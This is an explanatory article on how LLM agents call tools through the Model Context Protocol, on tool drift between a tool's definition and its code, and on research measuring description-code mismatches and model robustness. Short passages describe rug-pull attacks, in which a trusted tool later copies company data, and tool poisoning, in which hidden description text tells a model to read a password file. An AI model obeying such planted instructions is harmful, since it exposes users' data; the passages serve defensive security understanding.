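# Tool interfaces compiled from a single source: limiting what LLM agents can do and preventing tool drift

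## How an agent calls a tool and what the model sees

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up yesterday's sales figures or send an email. Developers therefore give the model tools, which are operations that ordinary software carries out when the model outputs a request for them. An LLM agent is a program that lets a model choose tools one after another and feeds each result back to the model.

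A tool has a definition, which the model sees, and a handler, which is the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. The tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. In the sample programs of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the programmer writes both the definition and the handler by hand, a few lines apart. Some engineers now declare each business figure once, in a version-controlled file, and generate the agent's tools from that file. Agrawal (2026) proposed this design in *REGAL* for company telemetry (the records that software sends back about its own running). What the design can fix depends on what passes between the model and the handler in an ordinary call.

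Take an invented company with a phone app. Its engineers count a session each time someone opens the app, and they mark a session as crashed if the app failed before the person closed it. Yesterday the version for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, had 60,000 sessions. Of these, 240 crashed, so the crash rate was 240 / 60,000 = 0.004, or 0.4%. The engineers want managers to be able to ask an agent for this number, and they write a tool called `get_crash_rate`:

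```
TOOL DEFINITION (the model reads this)    HANDLER (the model never sees this)

name: get_crash_rate                      def get_crash_rate(platform, date):
description: Crashed sessions divided         s = load_sessions(platform, date)
  by all sessions, for one platform           crashed = s.count(crashed=True)
  and one day, as a fraction.                 total = s.count()
arguments:                                    return {"crash_rate": crashed / total}
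  platform: "ios" or "android"
  date: YYYY-MM-DD
```

### From the question to the answer

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the agent application that lists and calls them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) announced the current revision, named for its release date, in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*. They put downloads of the protocol's main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

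The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a description and an input schema, according to the specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It can also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The reply also sets how long the client may reuse the list, which is five minutes (300,000 milliseconds) in the specification's sample reply. Since the July revision, the list no longer varies between connections, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records, although a server may still show different tools to callers with different permissions.

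The application then places the tool definitions, along with the user's question, in the LLM's context, which is the text it uses to produce the next word. Anthropic's software builds a system prompt (the block of instructions that precedes the conversation) that states the model has a set of tools and then lists their definitions. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for this prompt. OpenAI does much the same, in a syntax it has trained its models on, and bills the developer for the definitions as input text.

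Long tool lists use many tokens, the word fragments that models process. Dunkel (2026) estimates in *DADL* that a server covering about 200 operations of the code-hosting site GitHub takes up some 50,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. To reduce this, developers can defer some definitions. With OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model starts with only the name and description of a deferred tool, or of a tool group, and loads the rest when it searches for them. The model therefore sees at most the full definition, and may see less at first.

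Suppose a manager now asks for yesterday's crash rate on iOS, and yesterday was 4 December 2026. The model matches the question to the description of `get_crash_rate` and produces a short structured output with the tool's name and two arguments. It has to work out the date itself, from whatever the context tells it about today. The client turns this output into a `tools/call` request, which looks like this without its housekeeping fields:

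```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_crash_rate",
            "arguments": {"platform": "ios", "date": "2026-12-04"}}}
```

No data has been read or changed yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. The application can still refuse the call or ask a person to confirm it. If the call proceeds, the server checks the arguments and runs the handler. The handler loads the day's iOS sessions, counts 240 crashes among 60,000, divides, and returns 0.004. The client adds that result to the context, and the model writes a sentence telling the manager that the rate was 0.4%. For a longer task, the application repeats the cycle, sending each new result to the model until the model stops requesting tools.

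The protocol handles two kinds of failed calls differently. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, such as `get_crash_count`, the server rejects the request with an "Unknown tool" error. If the tool exists but the date is in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. The client should pass this result to the model so it can correct the date and try again.

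### What the protocol checks

MCP has rules about names and the structure of data. A tool's input schema specifies which arguments to expect, and the server must validate them. If the tool's definition also includes an output schema, the server must return data that fits it, and the client should check that the data does. For the crash rate, an output schema could require a field called `crash_rate` containing a number between 0 and 1.

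The schema cannot establish that the number is a crash rate. A handler that missed half of yesterday's crashes would return 120 / 60,000 = 0.002 instead of 0.004, and both are valid numbers between 0 and 1. The model would have little reason to suspect an error. Anthropic's documentation says the model receives the schema and the returned result but never the implementation, so the result is its only evidence about the handler. A crash rate of 40 would look odd to the model, but 0.2% would look like a plausible rate for a good day.

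OpenAI's sample code contains a harmless example of a tool whose definition does not match its behavior. The tool is defined as returning today's horoscope for an astrological sign, but its function returns the same prediction for every sign, that next Tuesday "you will befriend a baby otter". A programmer who reads the function can see that it is a placeholder. The model sees only the definition, so it cannot distinguish this tool from a working horoscope service.

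*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the model chooses tools from their descriptions and cannot inspect the code while it plans, and that MCP has no built-in way to verify that a description is accurate, complete or up to date. Dunkel attributes this omission to the protocol's deliberately minimal design, which standardises the interaction between client and tool but leaves the content of the tool list to whoever runs the server.

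Servers can use annotations to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these are unverified too. Model Context Protocol (2026) concedes that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. When the maintainers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint. Hints are still useful inside a company that runs both the client and the servers, where the client can skip confirmation for tools marked read-only, provided colleagues have marked them correctly.

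An MCP client can open a subscription and request notifications of changes to the tool list. Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids servers to send any type of notification that the client has not requested. If the client has requested these notifications, the server should send `notifications/tools/list_changed` when the list changes. In the specification's example, the message contains only its name, so the client has to call `tools/list` again and compare the lists itself to find out what changed.

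In the TypeScript software kit, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a server sends this message whenever its author registers, enables, disables or removes a tool, or updates the tool's description. All of these are changes to the list. If an engineer rewrites the body of the `get_crash_rate` handler and restarts the server, the tool computes something different but the list stays the same, so the notification rule does not apply. The client fetches the same definition as before, and the model reads the same sentence about crashed sessions.

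### Metrics and the semantic layer

The model depends on a tool's definition, and Anthropic tells developers that a detailed description is by far the most important factor in how well the tool performs. It recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. In its example of a stock-price tool, the poor description is a single short sentence about getting the price for a ticker. The good one adds that the tool covers companies on major US exchanges, returns the latest trade price in dollars, and gives no other information about the company. OpenAI suggests checking whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets, which it calls the intern test.

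An intern could probably call `get_crash_rate` from its one-sentence description, but might not be able to explain the answer to a manager, because "crash rate" can mean several things. Companies deal with this by defining metrics. A metric is a named business quantity with a fixed formula, fixed filters and a fixed level of aggregation. The formula here is crashed sessions divided by all sessions. The filters decide which sessions count, such as only those on iOS, or only those from customers and not from the company's own test phones.

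The level of aggregation, meaning the unit over which a rate is calculated, is easy to get wrong. The crash rate in the example is per session. A rate per user, the share of people who had at least one crash, could be very different even though it uses the same records. Combining days causes a similar problem. Suppose a partial outage the next day leaves only 1,000 sessions, of which 10 crash, a rate of 1%. Averaging the two daily rates gives (0.4% + 1%) / 2 = 0.7%, while adding up the sessions first gives 250 / 61,000, or about 0.41%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and a manager who asked for "the crash rate over the last two days" could receive either. `get_crash_rate` avoids this ambiguity by returning one day at a time, but an agent reintroduces it by calling the tool twice and averaging the results.

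Somebody has to write these choices down in a form that software can use. Databases usually store tables of sessions, with columns for the device, the start time and perhaps a code for how the session ended, and the crash rate has to be calculated from them. A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that maps each business term to the relevant tables and the formula for computing it. Its entry for crash rate would specify the table, the code that marks a crash, the filters and the level of aggregation. Dashboards, monthly reports and agents can then all use the same entry, so two departments that ask for the crash rate should get the same figure.

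The hand-written `get_crash_rate` has no such entry. Its metric is defined twice, as an English sentence in the description and as arithmetic in the handler. The two definitions agree today because the same engineers wrote both with the same formula in mind.

### Two problems with tools

This arrangement can let an agent do too much. `get_crash_rate` answers one kind of question about two platforms, but `execute_sql`, an example tool in the MCP specification, accepts any database query as text, so an agent with that tool can attempt anything the database account allows. The specification requires servers to implement proper access controls but doesn't specify how. When Microsoft introduced a toolkit for governing agents in April 2026, it noted that MCP has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs. A tool's behavior can also stop matching its definition, a problem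 called tool drift, when people change the description and the handler separately. If an engineer responds to a complaint from the mobile team by making the handler count users instead of sessions, later calls will still succeed, but the agent will keep telling managers that the figure is crashed sessions divided by all sessions.

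## Tool drift: what it is and how often it occurs

Agrawal uses the term tool drift to describe systems in which the tool definition that the model reads and the software behind it change independently, until the model's understanding of the tool no longer matches what the software computes. Agrawal treats this as a governance risk because a company can revise a metric without updating the tool's documentation, and the resulting misreadings are hard to audit.

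### A change to the crash rate

Suppose the mobile team at the invented company decides that background crashes should no longer count. A phone often keeps an app running after its owner has switched to another one, and if the app fails there, the owner may never notice. On 4 December, 60 of the 240 crashed sessions failed in the background. An engineer edits one line of the `get_crash_rate` handler:

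```
before:  crashed = s.count(crashed=True)
after:   crashed = s.count(crashed=True, in_background=False)
```

The tool now returns 0.3% (180 / 60,000) for the same day, where it used to return 0.4%. Nobody edits the description, which still reads "Crashed sessions divided by all sessions".

The following Friday has the same numbers, with 60,000 sessions and 240 crashes, 60 of them in the background. A manager gives the agent last week's report, which contains the old figure of 0.4%, and asks whether the app has become more stable. The agent calls the tool, gets 0.3%, and calculates (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 25%. It tells the manager that the crash rate has fallen by a quarter, although the app crashed just as often as it had the week before.

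The false improvement appears when an agent compares a new result with a number saved before the handler changed, whether in a report, a chat history or a cache. If the agent had called the tool for both Fridays, the new handler would have returned 0.3% twice and the agent would have correctly reported no change, though it would still have told the manager that the figure covered all crashes.

The agent may trust the 0.3% more because a tool returned it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), researchers planted a false code in an artificial assignment task for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when it arrived as a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. A second study found the same contrast. Because the experiment used one model and a synthetic task, the exact rates are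 a poor guide to how often an agent would trust crash figures.

Drift can also occur when the description is updated but the code is not. If the team agrees on the new formula and a colleague adds "excluding background crashes" to the description, but the engineer never ships the new handler, the tool still counts background crashes.

Tool drift can also start in the data the handler reads. If the nightly job that fills the sessions table stops marking background crashes, `get_crash_rate` returns 0.3% even though nobody has changed its handler or description. This still fits Agrawal's definition, which covers the computation the system runs, not just the handler's code.

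Nexla's *Schema Drift Reaches the Tool Definition* describes a logistics company's agent with a tool called `list_orders`, whose definition listed four order statuses. The order system then gained a fifth, for orders awaiting a compliance check. When staff asked how many orders were stuck, the agent filtered by the four listed statuses and left out every order on hold, which meant 412 orders in the first week and 2,060 by the third. No call failed, and the omission was discovered only when an analyst ran the query by hand. Nexla sells software for this problem and presents the timeline as an illustration based on an anonymised incident, so the case shows how drift can cause errors but is not evidence of how often it does. In another Nexla example, a finance team redefines net revenue to exclude partner rebates, while the tool's description still reads "revenue after discounts".

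Tools in published software have also changed behaviour while their definitions stayed the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared releases of several MCP servers. Two releases of the reference server for Git, the version-control program, had the same definition for the relevant tool but gave the same call different effects. In the read-only mode of DBHub, a database server, version 0.22.2 let a call change the database, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five runs. This change was a repair, since it made the behaviour match the read-only label.

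The same researchers found a subtler problem in GitHub's server. Between versions 1.3 and 1.4, its developers changed the default for a new repository from public to private and updated the tool definition to match. Each version is consistent with its own definition, but an agent can prepare a call using the old definition and send it to the new version, which then creates a private repository where the agent expected a public one. If the operator rolls the server back to 1.3, an agent still using the 1.4 definition can make the more serious mistake of publishing code it expected to keep private.

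### Problems that resemble drift

Some tool descriptions are wrong from the first release. If the engineers had excluded background crashes from the beginning and written the same description, the agent would still mislead managers about what the figure covers, but the tool would not have drifted. The saved numbers would also show no false improvement, because they would all use the same formula. Comparing old and new versions cannot reveal this kind of mismatch, so someone has to compare the description with the code.

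A surface change alters a tool's definition but not its behaviour. The engineers might rename the `platform` argument to `os`, reword the description, or add a similar tool beside `get_crash_rate`. Experiments have shown that such edits can cause errors in models' tool use, but the definition remains accurate.

These terms have no settled meaning. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses "interface drift" for harmless edits of this kind, whereas Agrawal uses it for hand-coded tools that diverge from the data. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), "tool-drift" means that an agent uses its tools less well because its stored memories of the user are biased.

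*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attack called a rug pull, in which a malicious tool passes approval because reviewers see only its metadata and declared interface, then begins to misbehave once people trust it. For example, an outside supplier of `get_crash_rate` could wait a month and then start copying the company's session records to its own computers. The hostile code may have been in the handler from the start, set to run on a certain date.

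A supplier can deliberately change a tool's behaviour while leaving its definition the same, which can look just like drift to the client. The remedy that works depends on intent. Agrawal proposes generating the definition and the handler from one declaration, which helps engineers who forget to update a description. It doesn't protect clients from a supplier who controls the declaration and wants to mislead them, so they need separate defences, such as refusing any tool that differs from the approved version.

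Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model inside a tool's description, such as a sentence telling it to read a file of passwords before each call. The rest of the description may match the handler's behavior exactly, so a poisoned tool need not contain any mismatch. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched 14,353 public servers for overt poisoning and found none. The implied upper bound of about 0.03% is too low, because the scanner looks for poisoning in tool definitions and recovered them from only about a third of the code repositories. It would also miss disguised instructions.

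### How many tools are wrong about themselves

Shi and colleagues measured mismatches of every origin, under the name description-code inconsistency. They write a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the model sees, namely the name, schema and description, and C is the code. The symbol Φ stands for functionality, and Ψ for effects on the tool's surroundings, such as changed files or transmitted data. Each has a claimed version, which comes from D, and an actual version, which comes from C. A tool is inconsistent if

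```
Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act     or     Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

A tool is inconsistent with its definition if it does something other than what the definition claims, or if it has an effect that the definition does not disclose. A mismatch in functionality counts in either direction, but a mismatch in effects counts only when the effect is undisclosed. If a tool's description mentions a log file that the code never writes, the tool's effects are still consistent with its definition.

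Shi and colleagues divide the two main types into seven subtypes and illustrate each with a tool that searches files:

| Main type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared | The description covers local files, but the code also searches cloud storage |
| | Overclaimed | The description covers local and cloud files, but the code searches only local ones |
| | Misclaimed | The description is of a search, but the code deletes the file |
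| | Ambiguous | The description is only "Process local files" |
| Undeclared side effects | Resource overconsumption | The code indexes the whole disk before searching |
| | State mutation | The code changes the folder's access permissions |
| | Data leakage | The code uploads the user's query to an outside server |

By this scheme the drifted `get_crash_rate` overclaims, since its description covers all crashes and its handler counts only some.

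Shi and colleagues found mismatched functionality in a public tool that is described as providing local weather forecasts but whose code looks up exchange rates. Their example of an undeclared side effect is a tool that sends a document to a conversion service and returns the text, but also saves an intermediate file on each run, so files accumulate on the disk. Some tools have both faults. For example, one tool that submits orders to a financial exchange is described as requiring the user's approval before each order, but its code submits orders without asking.

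Shi and colleagues had thousands of tools to check, too many to read by hand, so they built DCIChecker, a detector that reads code without running it. For each tool, it gathers the function the server calls first, the project's own helper functions up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then gives the tool's description and the code to an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

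The wording of the question mattered a great deal. DCIChecker uses a direct prompt, which asks the model whether the description and code are consistent, and a reverse prompt, which asks whether they are inconsistent. The model answers each with a label and its reasons. DCIChecker accepts the labels if they agree. If they differ, even if only in subtype, it sends the model both sets of reasons in an arbitration prompt that asks for a final verdict.

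To test DCIChecker, the researchers randomly sampled 400 real tools, 200 that it had passed and 200 that it had flagged. Two researchers independently judged whether each tool was inconsistent, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that DCIChecker flagged.

| Prompts used | Precision | Recall |
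|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reverse only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The model missed more than half of the inconsistent tools when asked whether a tool was consistent. When the question was whether a tool was inconsistent, it flagged all of them, but also many that were fine. Arbitration was needed for 153 of the 400 tools. DCIChecker flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools, while the best of the four existing security scanners tested flagged 50, though those scanners were designed to find other problems.

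The recall of 97.46% overstates how well DCIChecker performs on the full collection, because tools it had flagged made up half the test sample but only about one in nine of all the tools it could check. The reviewers found 5 inconsistent tools among the 200 that DCIChecker had passed, or 2.5%. If the same rate holds for all 15,123 tools that it passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,830, for a recall of roughly 83%. This estimate is based on only five tools, but the true number of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat higher than the published count.

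That count covers 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. DCIChecker found 1,907 of the tools inconsistent, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 had no description, so they could not be checked. The Python software kit can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, and some programmers may not realise that without the comment, the model gets no description. Among the 17,030 tools with a description, 11.20% were inconsistent. The inconsistent tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total. Mismatched functionality made up about three-quarters of the cases, and undeclared side effects made up the rest. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4%, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that many descriptions include features that the programmer intended to build.

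If that reading is right, many of these tools never drifted. The exchange-rate tool with the weather description, for example, looks like the result of careless copying. Shi and colleagues name stale documentation and changing code among the possible causes, but they examined each tool at only one moment, so they could not tell when a mismatch arose. An overclaiming description would look the same whether a programmer never built a feature or removed it later.

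The clustering of the faults weakly suggests that many were there from the start. About 8% of the servers (183) account for 60% of the inconsistent tools. In servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of those tools shared the server's most common subtype of inconsistency. Shi and colleagues suggest that programmers repeat habits and templates from one tool to the next. But a later change to code that several tools share could produce the same pattern.

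The snapshot gives a rough upper limit on drift. Every drifted tool is also inconsistent, so the share of tools in this collection with drift in their own code can hardly exceed the share with any mismatch, about 10% to 13%. This limit excludes drift that begins upstream, because DCIChecker checks the project's code but not the data. It would pass a `get_crash_rate` tool whose sessions table had changed meaning. The figure also doesn't carry over directly to tools inside companies. The collection came from public marketplaces, where anyone can publish a server, and a company's own tools for its metrics may be better or worse maintained.

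### How often servers change

Kraishan measured how server listings in the public MCP registry changed between versions. The registry is a catalogue in which developers list their servers, and it keeps a record of each version they publish. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan took the 8,900 servers with more than one version and compared each version with the next, making 37,160 comparisons. Each comparison covered the server's description, the software packages that a user installs, and the web addresses at which the server runs.

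Just over half of these servers (51.1%) changed at least one of the three. Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. In the public MCP registry, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved to a different host. The protocol does not notify clients that have already installed a server when it moves. Kraishan regards such a move as the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull, but adds that most of the 370 were surely routine migrations.

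The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Kraishan's method counts every edit to a description as silent, so a corrected spelling mistake has the same weight as a new purpose. Edited descriptions appear in 3,242 servers, about nine-tenths of those with a silent change. The percentages also exclude most servers, because they had published only one version and there was nothing to compare it with. The servers that changed make up about 21% of the whole public MCP registry.

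Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical user who reviewed one of these servers when installing it was reviewing something that had already changed. The short interval may simply reflect developers who publish a listing, notice an error and correct it the same day.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security weakness. However, only 56% of the scanner findings that Kraishan checked by hand were correct, and the study cannot establish causation. Kraishan thinks frequent changes and weaknesses both come from teams with loose working habits.

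None of this measures tool drift directly, because the public MCP registry does not store tool definitions (none of the 72,606 records contains any). The description that Kraishan tracked is a sentence or two about the whole server, and it can change when the tools do not. Conversely, the developers of a crash-reporting server could rewrite every handler and tool description without changing its listing. Kraishan therefore thinks the census understates how unstable the servers are. It could either understate or overstate drift, however, since a server that updates its definitions and handlers together changes without drifting. According to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), an earlier study by Bharti has the same gap, because it tracked the registry's listings over time and not how the servers behave.

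### What bug reports add

If drift were common, some of it should appear in bug reports. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sorted 407 bug reports about MCP servers and found seven that concerned mismatched or outdated tool interfaces, such as a function that expects different arguments from the ones it receives. These faults tend to produce an error, but a drifted crash rate produces none, so users have no reason to report it.

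A survey in the same study suggests that people encounter misleading documentation far more often than they report it. Documentation faults made up about 7% of the labels that the researchers gave to the reports, but 64.5% of the practitioners who answered the question had encountered them. The survey had only 41 valid responses, and the category covers guides and sample code more than tool descriptions.

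In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) found faults that are harder to notice among 833 discussions of confirmed bugs. Some servers accept a setting and then ignore it. In one case, a user had turned off logging of response contents in one plug-in, but the contents still appeared in the log because a second plug-in had the same setting turned on and overrode the first. The user could see the contradiction by opening the log, but a manager who receives 0.3% from an agent has no comparable way to check the figure.

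To count drift itself, researchers would need the definition and handler of the same tool at two or more dates, so that they could find definitions that were true in one release and false in a later one. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compares the argument schemas of successive releases of real servers, but it would miss an edit inside a handler. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected the version histories of 515 MCP servers and catalogued changes that include edits to a description alone and the replacement of a tool with a new implementation. Running a detector like DCIChecker on each release in those histories would give a first estimate of how often a true description becomes false.

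## How models cope when a tool's definition changes

After a surface change, such as a renamed argument or a new tool added beside an old one, the model has to read the new definitions and produce a call that fits them. Several research groups have measured how often models fail to do this by giving them the same requests with the original and edited definitions.

### Small edits and one attempt at repair

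In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy write what the model sees as I = (d, s, C), where d is the tool's description, s is its argument schema, and C is the set of tools on offer. A change Δ combines three operators, one for each part:

```
Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d
```

The description operator δ_d adds, for example, a sample call that uses an argument's old name. The schema operator δ_s renames or reorders arguments. The last operator, δ_c, adds distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with that of the right tool, which still works as before.

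Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They tested it on 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, in which several people mention the details needed for a call at different points, and on 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The DICE-300 tests added one distractor, while the BFCL-200 tests added three and used more kinds of edits to the descriptions and schemas.

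After the changes, the model made the correct call in 71.7% of the DICE-300 conversations. In a separate run with the same changes, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.3%. The drop was larger on BFCL-200, where the model got 58.0% right after the changes. Of its 84 failures there, 45 were on requests it had handled correctly before, a loss of up to 22.5 percentage points.

The researchers then added SchemaShield-Lite, a program that checks each call against the current definition and gives the model one chance to repair a faulty one. Suppose the engineers rename the `platform` argument of `get_crash_rate` to `os`, but leave an old sample call in the description. A manager asks for the iOS crash rate on 4 December, and the model copies the sample:

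```
first call:    get_crash_rate(platform="ios", date="2026-12-04")
errors found:  required argument "os" is missing
               "platform" is not an argument of this tool
second call:   get_crash_rate(os="ios", date="2026-12-04")
```

Between the two calls, SchemaShield-Lite sends the model the conversation, the faulty call, the errors, and a tool card, which is a compact summary of the tool's current name, description and arguments. Where the provider allows it, SchemaShield-Lite also forces the model to use the tool named in the first call. If that call named no tool, the model must choose one from the list before trying again. That extra step raised accuracy after repair from 72.5% to 80.5% on BFCL-200, and from 78.0% to 81.3% on DICE-300.

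Accuracy on DICE-300 is higher after repair than before the definition changed because the program also fixes unrelated errors. These account for 10 of the 29 calls it corrected on DICE-300 and 12 of the 45 on BFCL-200. The program broke no correct calls, but this is less impressive given that it intervenes only when a call fails validation.

To find out whether a second attempt alone would have helped as much, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the repair with two simpler methods, in separate runs whose scores differ slightly from the main ones:

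| Method | DICE-300 | BFCL-200 |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Told that the call was invalid, with a list of tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Repeating the prompt was bound to help little, because the researchers had set the model to give nearly the same output each time. The list of tool names is a fairer comparison, but it also helped much less than the specific error messages, so those messages seem to matter.

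In the main runs, repair used 32.6% more tokens on DICE-300 and 47.1% more on BFCL-200. Each repair took about 13 seconds in a timed BFCL-200 run, or 3.5 seconds when averaged over all requests. Preventing errors may take fewer tokens and less time than repairing them. When the researchers put the tool card in the first prompt and made no repairs, accuracy on the changed BFCL-200 tools was 81.0%, compared with 64.0% without the card.

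They also applied each operator on its own to DICE-300. Editing the description lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points (four conversations), and editing the schema lowered it by 0.7 (two conversations). Accuracy before any change varied by three conversations between runs, so these effects could be noise. Adding a distractor lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all the changes together (5.0). However, every DICE-300 conversation originally came with a single tool, so the model only had to choose between tools once the distractor was added. Adding a distractor to a list of 25 tools might do less harm.

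The researchers designed these changes themselves and checked them against 11 changelog entries from the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched the study's description or schema edits, three resembled added tools, and two were larger redesigns outside the study's scope. The results also vary by model. On BFCL-200, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-4-Scout both scored 63.5% before repair. Repair raised Qwen's score to 84.5% but Llama's only to 66.5%, because Llama often left out the tool's name. GPT-4o-mini, the one commercial model tested, had lost only 2.5 points before repair.

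### Renaming the tool itself

Those operators all leave the right tool's name unchanged. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a name change on Qwen3.5-9B. The model called a wrong or nonexistent tool in 19.4% of cases with the original definitions, 29.3% with rewritten descriptions, 36.0% with similarly named distractors, and 47.5% with the right tool replaced by an equivalent one under another name. The same replacement raised the rate for four stronger models from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%.

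Models seem to expect tools to have certain names. Qi and colleagues took away the tool list and asked each of six models ten times which tool it would call for each request. On average, a model's most frequent answer made up 61% to 78% of its answers, depending on the model. Models rarely made errors when the real tool matched their most frequent answer. When it didn't match, errors increased with how consistently the model had given that answer. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives examples of trained agents that keep calling a tool by its old name after it has been renamed.

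Training a model on a fixed set of tools can make this worse. One training method, Gorilla, cut Qwen's wrong-tool rate from 19.4% to 9.1% with the original definitions, but raised it from 47.5% to 53.7% with the renamed tools. Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern in all five methods they tested. Their own remedy strengthens the model's attention to the current definitions when its internal activity shows a conflict, so companies that can access their model only through a provider's API can't use it.

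A call to an old name at least fails visibly, because an MCP server answers it with an "Unknown tool" error.

### Tests built from server histories

*MCPEvol-Bench* uses changes that real developers made. The paper examines 9,273 versions of 515 servers and finds that by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and dropped another 22.1%. In published packages, developers most often reworded a tool's description or added a tool. On servers that a hosting platform ran remotely, they more often reworded an argument's description or added an optional argument.

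Many old versions no longer ran, so the researchers could not just test agents on them. Instead, they turned the patterns into 11 editing instructions and had Claude Opus 4.5 apply these to the code of 123 working servers, one instruction per round. Another model then wrote test cases to check that the edited tools worked. Agents attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions after three and five rounds of edits, with about 26 tools available for each task. An LLM graded how well they fulfilled each task from 1 to 10, so the figures below are average grades, not success rates.

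| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

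Nine of the 12 models did worse after five rounds. The three that did not, including Gemma and the small Qwen model, had started with low or middling grades.

Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, which agrees with the distractor result on DICE-300. Rewording a tool's description lowered them by 0.81 points, far more than the DICE-300 test would suggest, while removing tools or arguments made little difference. These estimates are rough because many servers had several edits, and the researchers divided the effect equally among those edits.

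Errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while malformed calls and poor tool choices hardly increased. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city and found all of them. With the edited tools, it read in a description that another tool could look up station codes, so it looked up two codes, searched only between those two stations, and missed the other trains. Every call was valid, so a program like SchemaShield-Lite would have had nothing to repair.

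These falls may be weaker evidence of trouble adapting to change than they appear. The agents started each task afresh and had no old definitions to unlearn. The researchers had also written the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that an agent could complete there, so almost any edit was likely to make them harder. A smaller test with 50 real past versions fits this explanation, since GPT-5.4's average grade was lower on the older servers (6.63) than on the current ones (7.56).

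### Valid calls that return wrong numbers

If the engineers rename `platform` to `os`, a call with the old argument name is invalid, and any validator can catch it. If they instead make the handler ignore background crashes, the old call stays valid and its result still fits the output schema, so the model itself would have to detect that the number is wrong.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often models cope with faulty tool calls. Six models, three of them reasoning models, worked through 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Some of these faulty calls returned an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool, or an unknown argument, as happens when an argument is renamed. Others succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

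The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of cases, and a wrong value in 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked properly. The reasoning models' detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of their ordinary counterparts. In a further test, telling two Claude models to check every result made no measurable difference.

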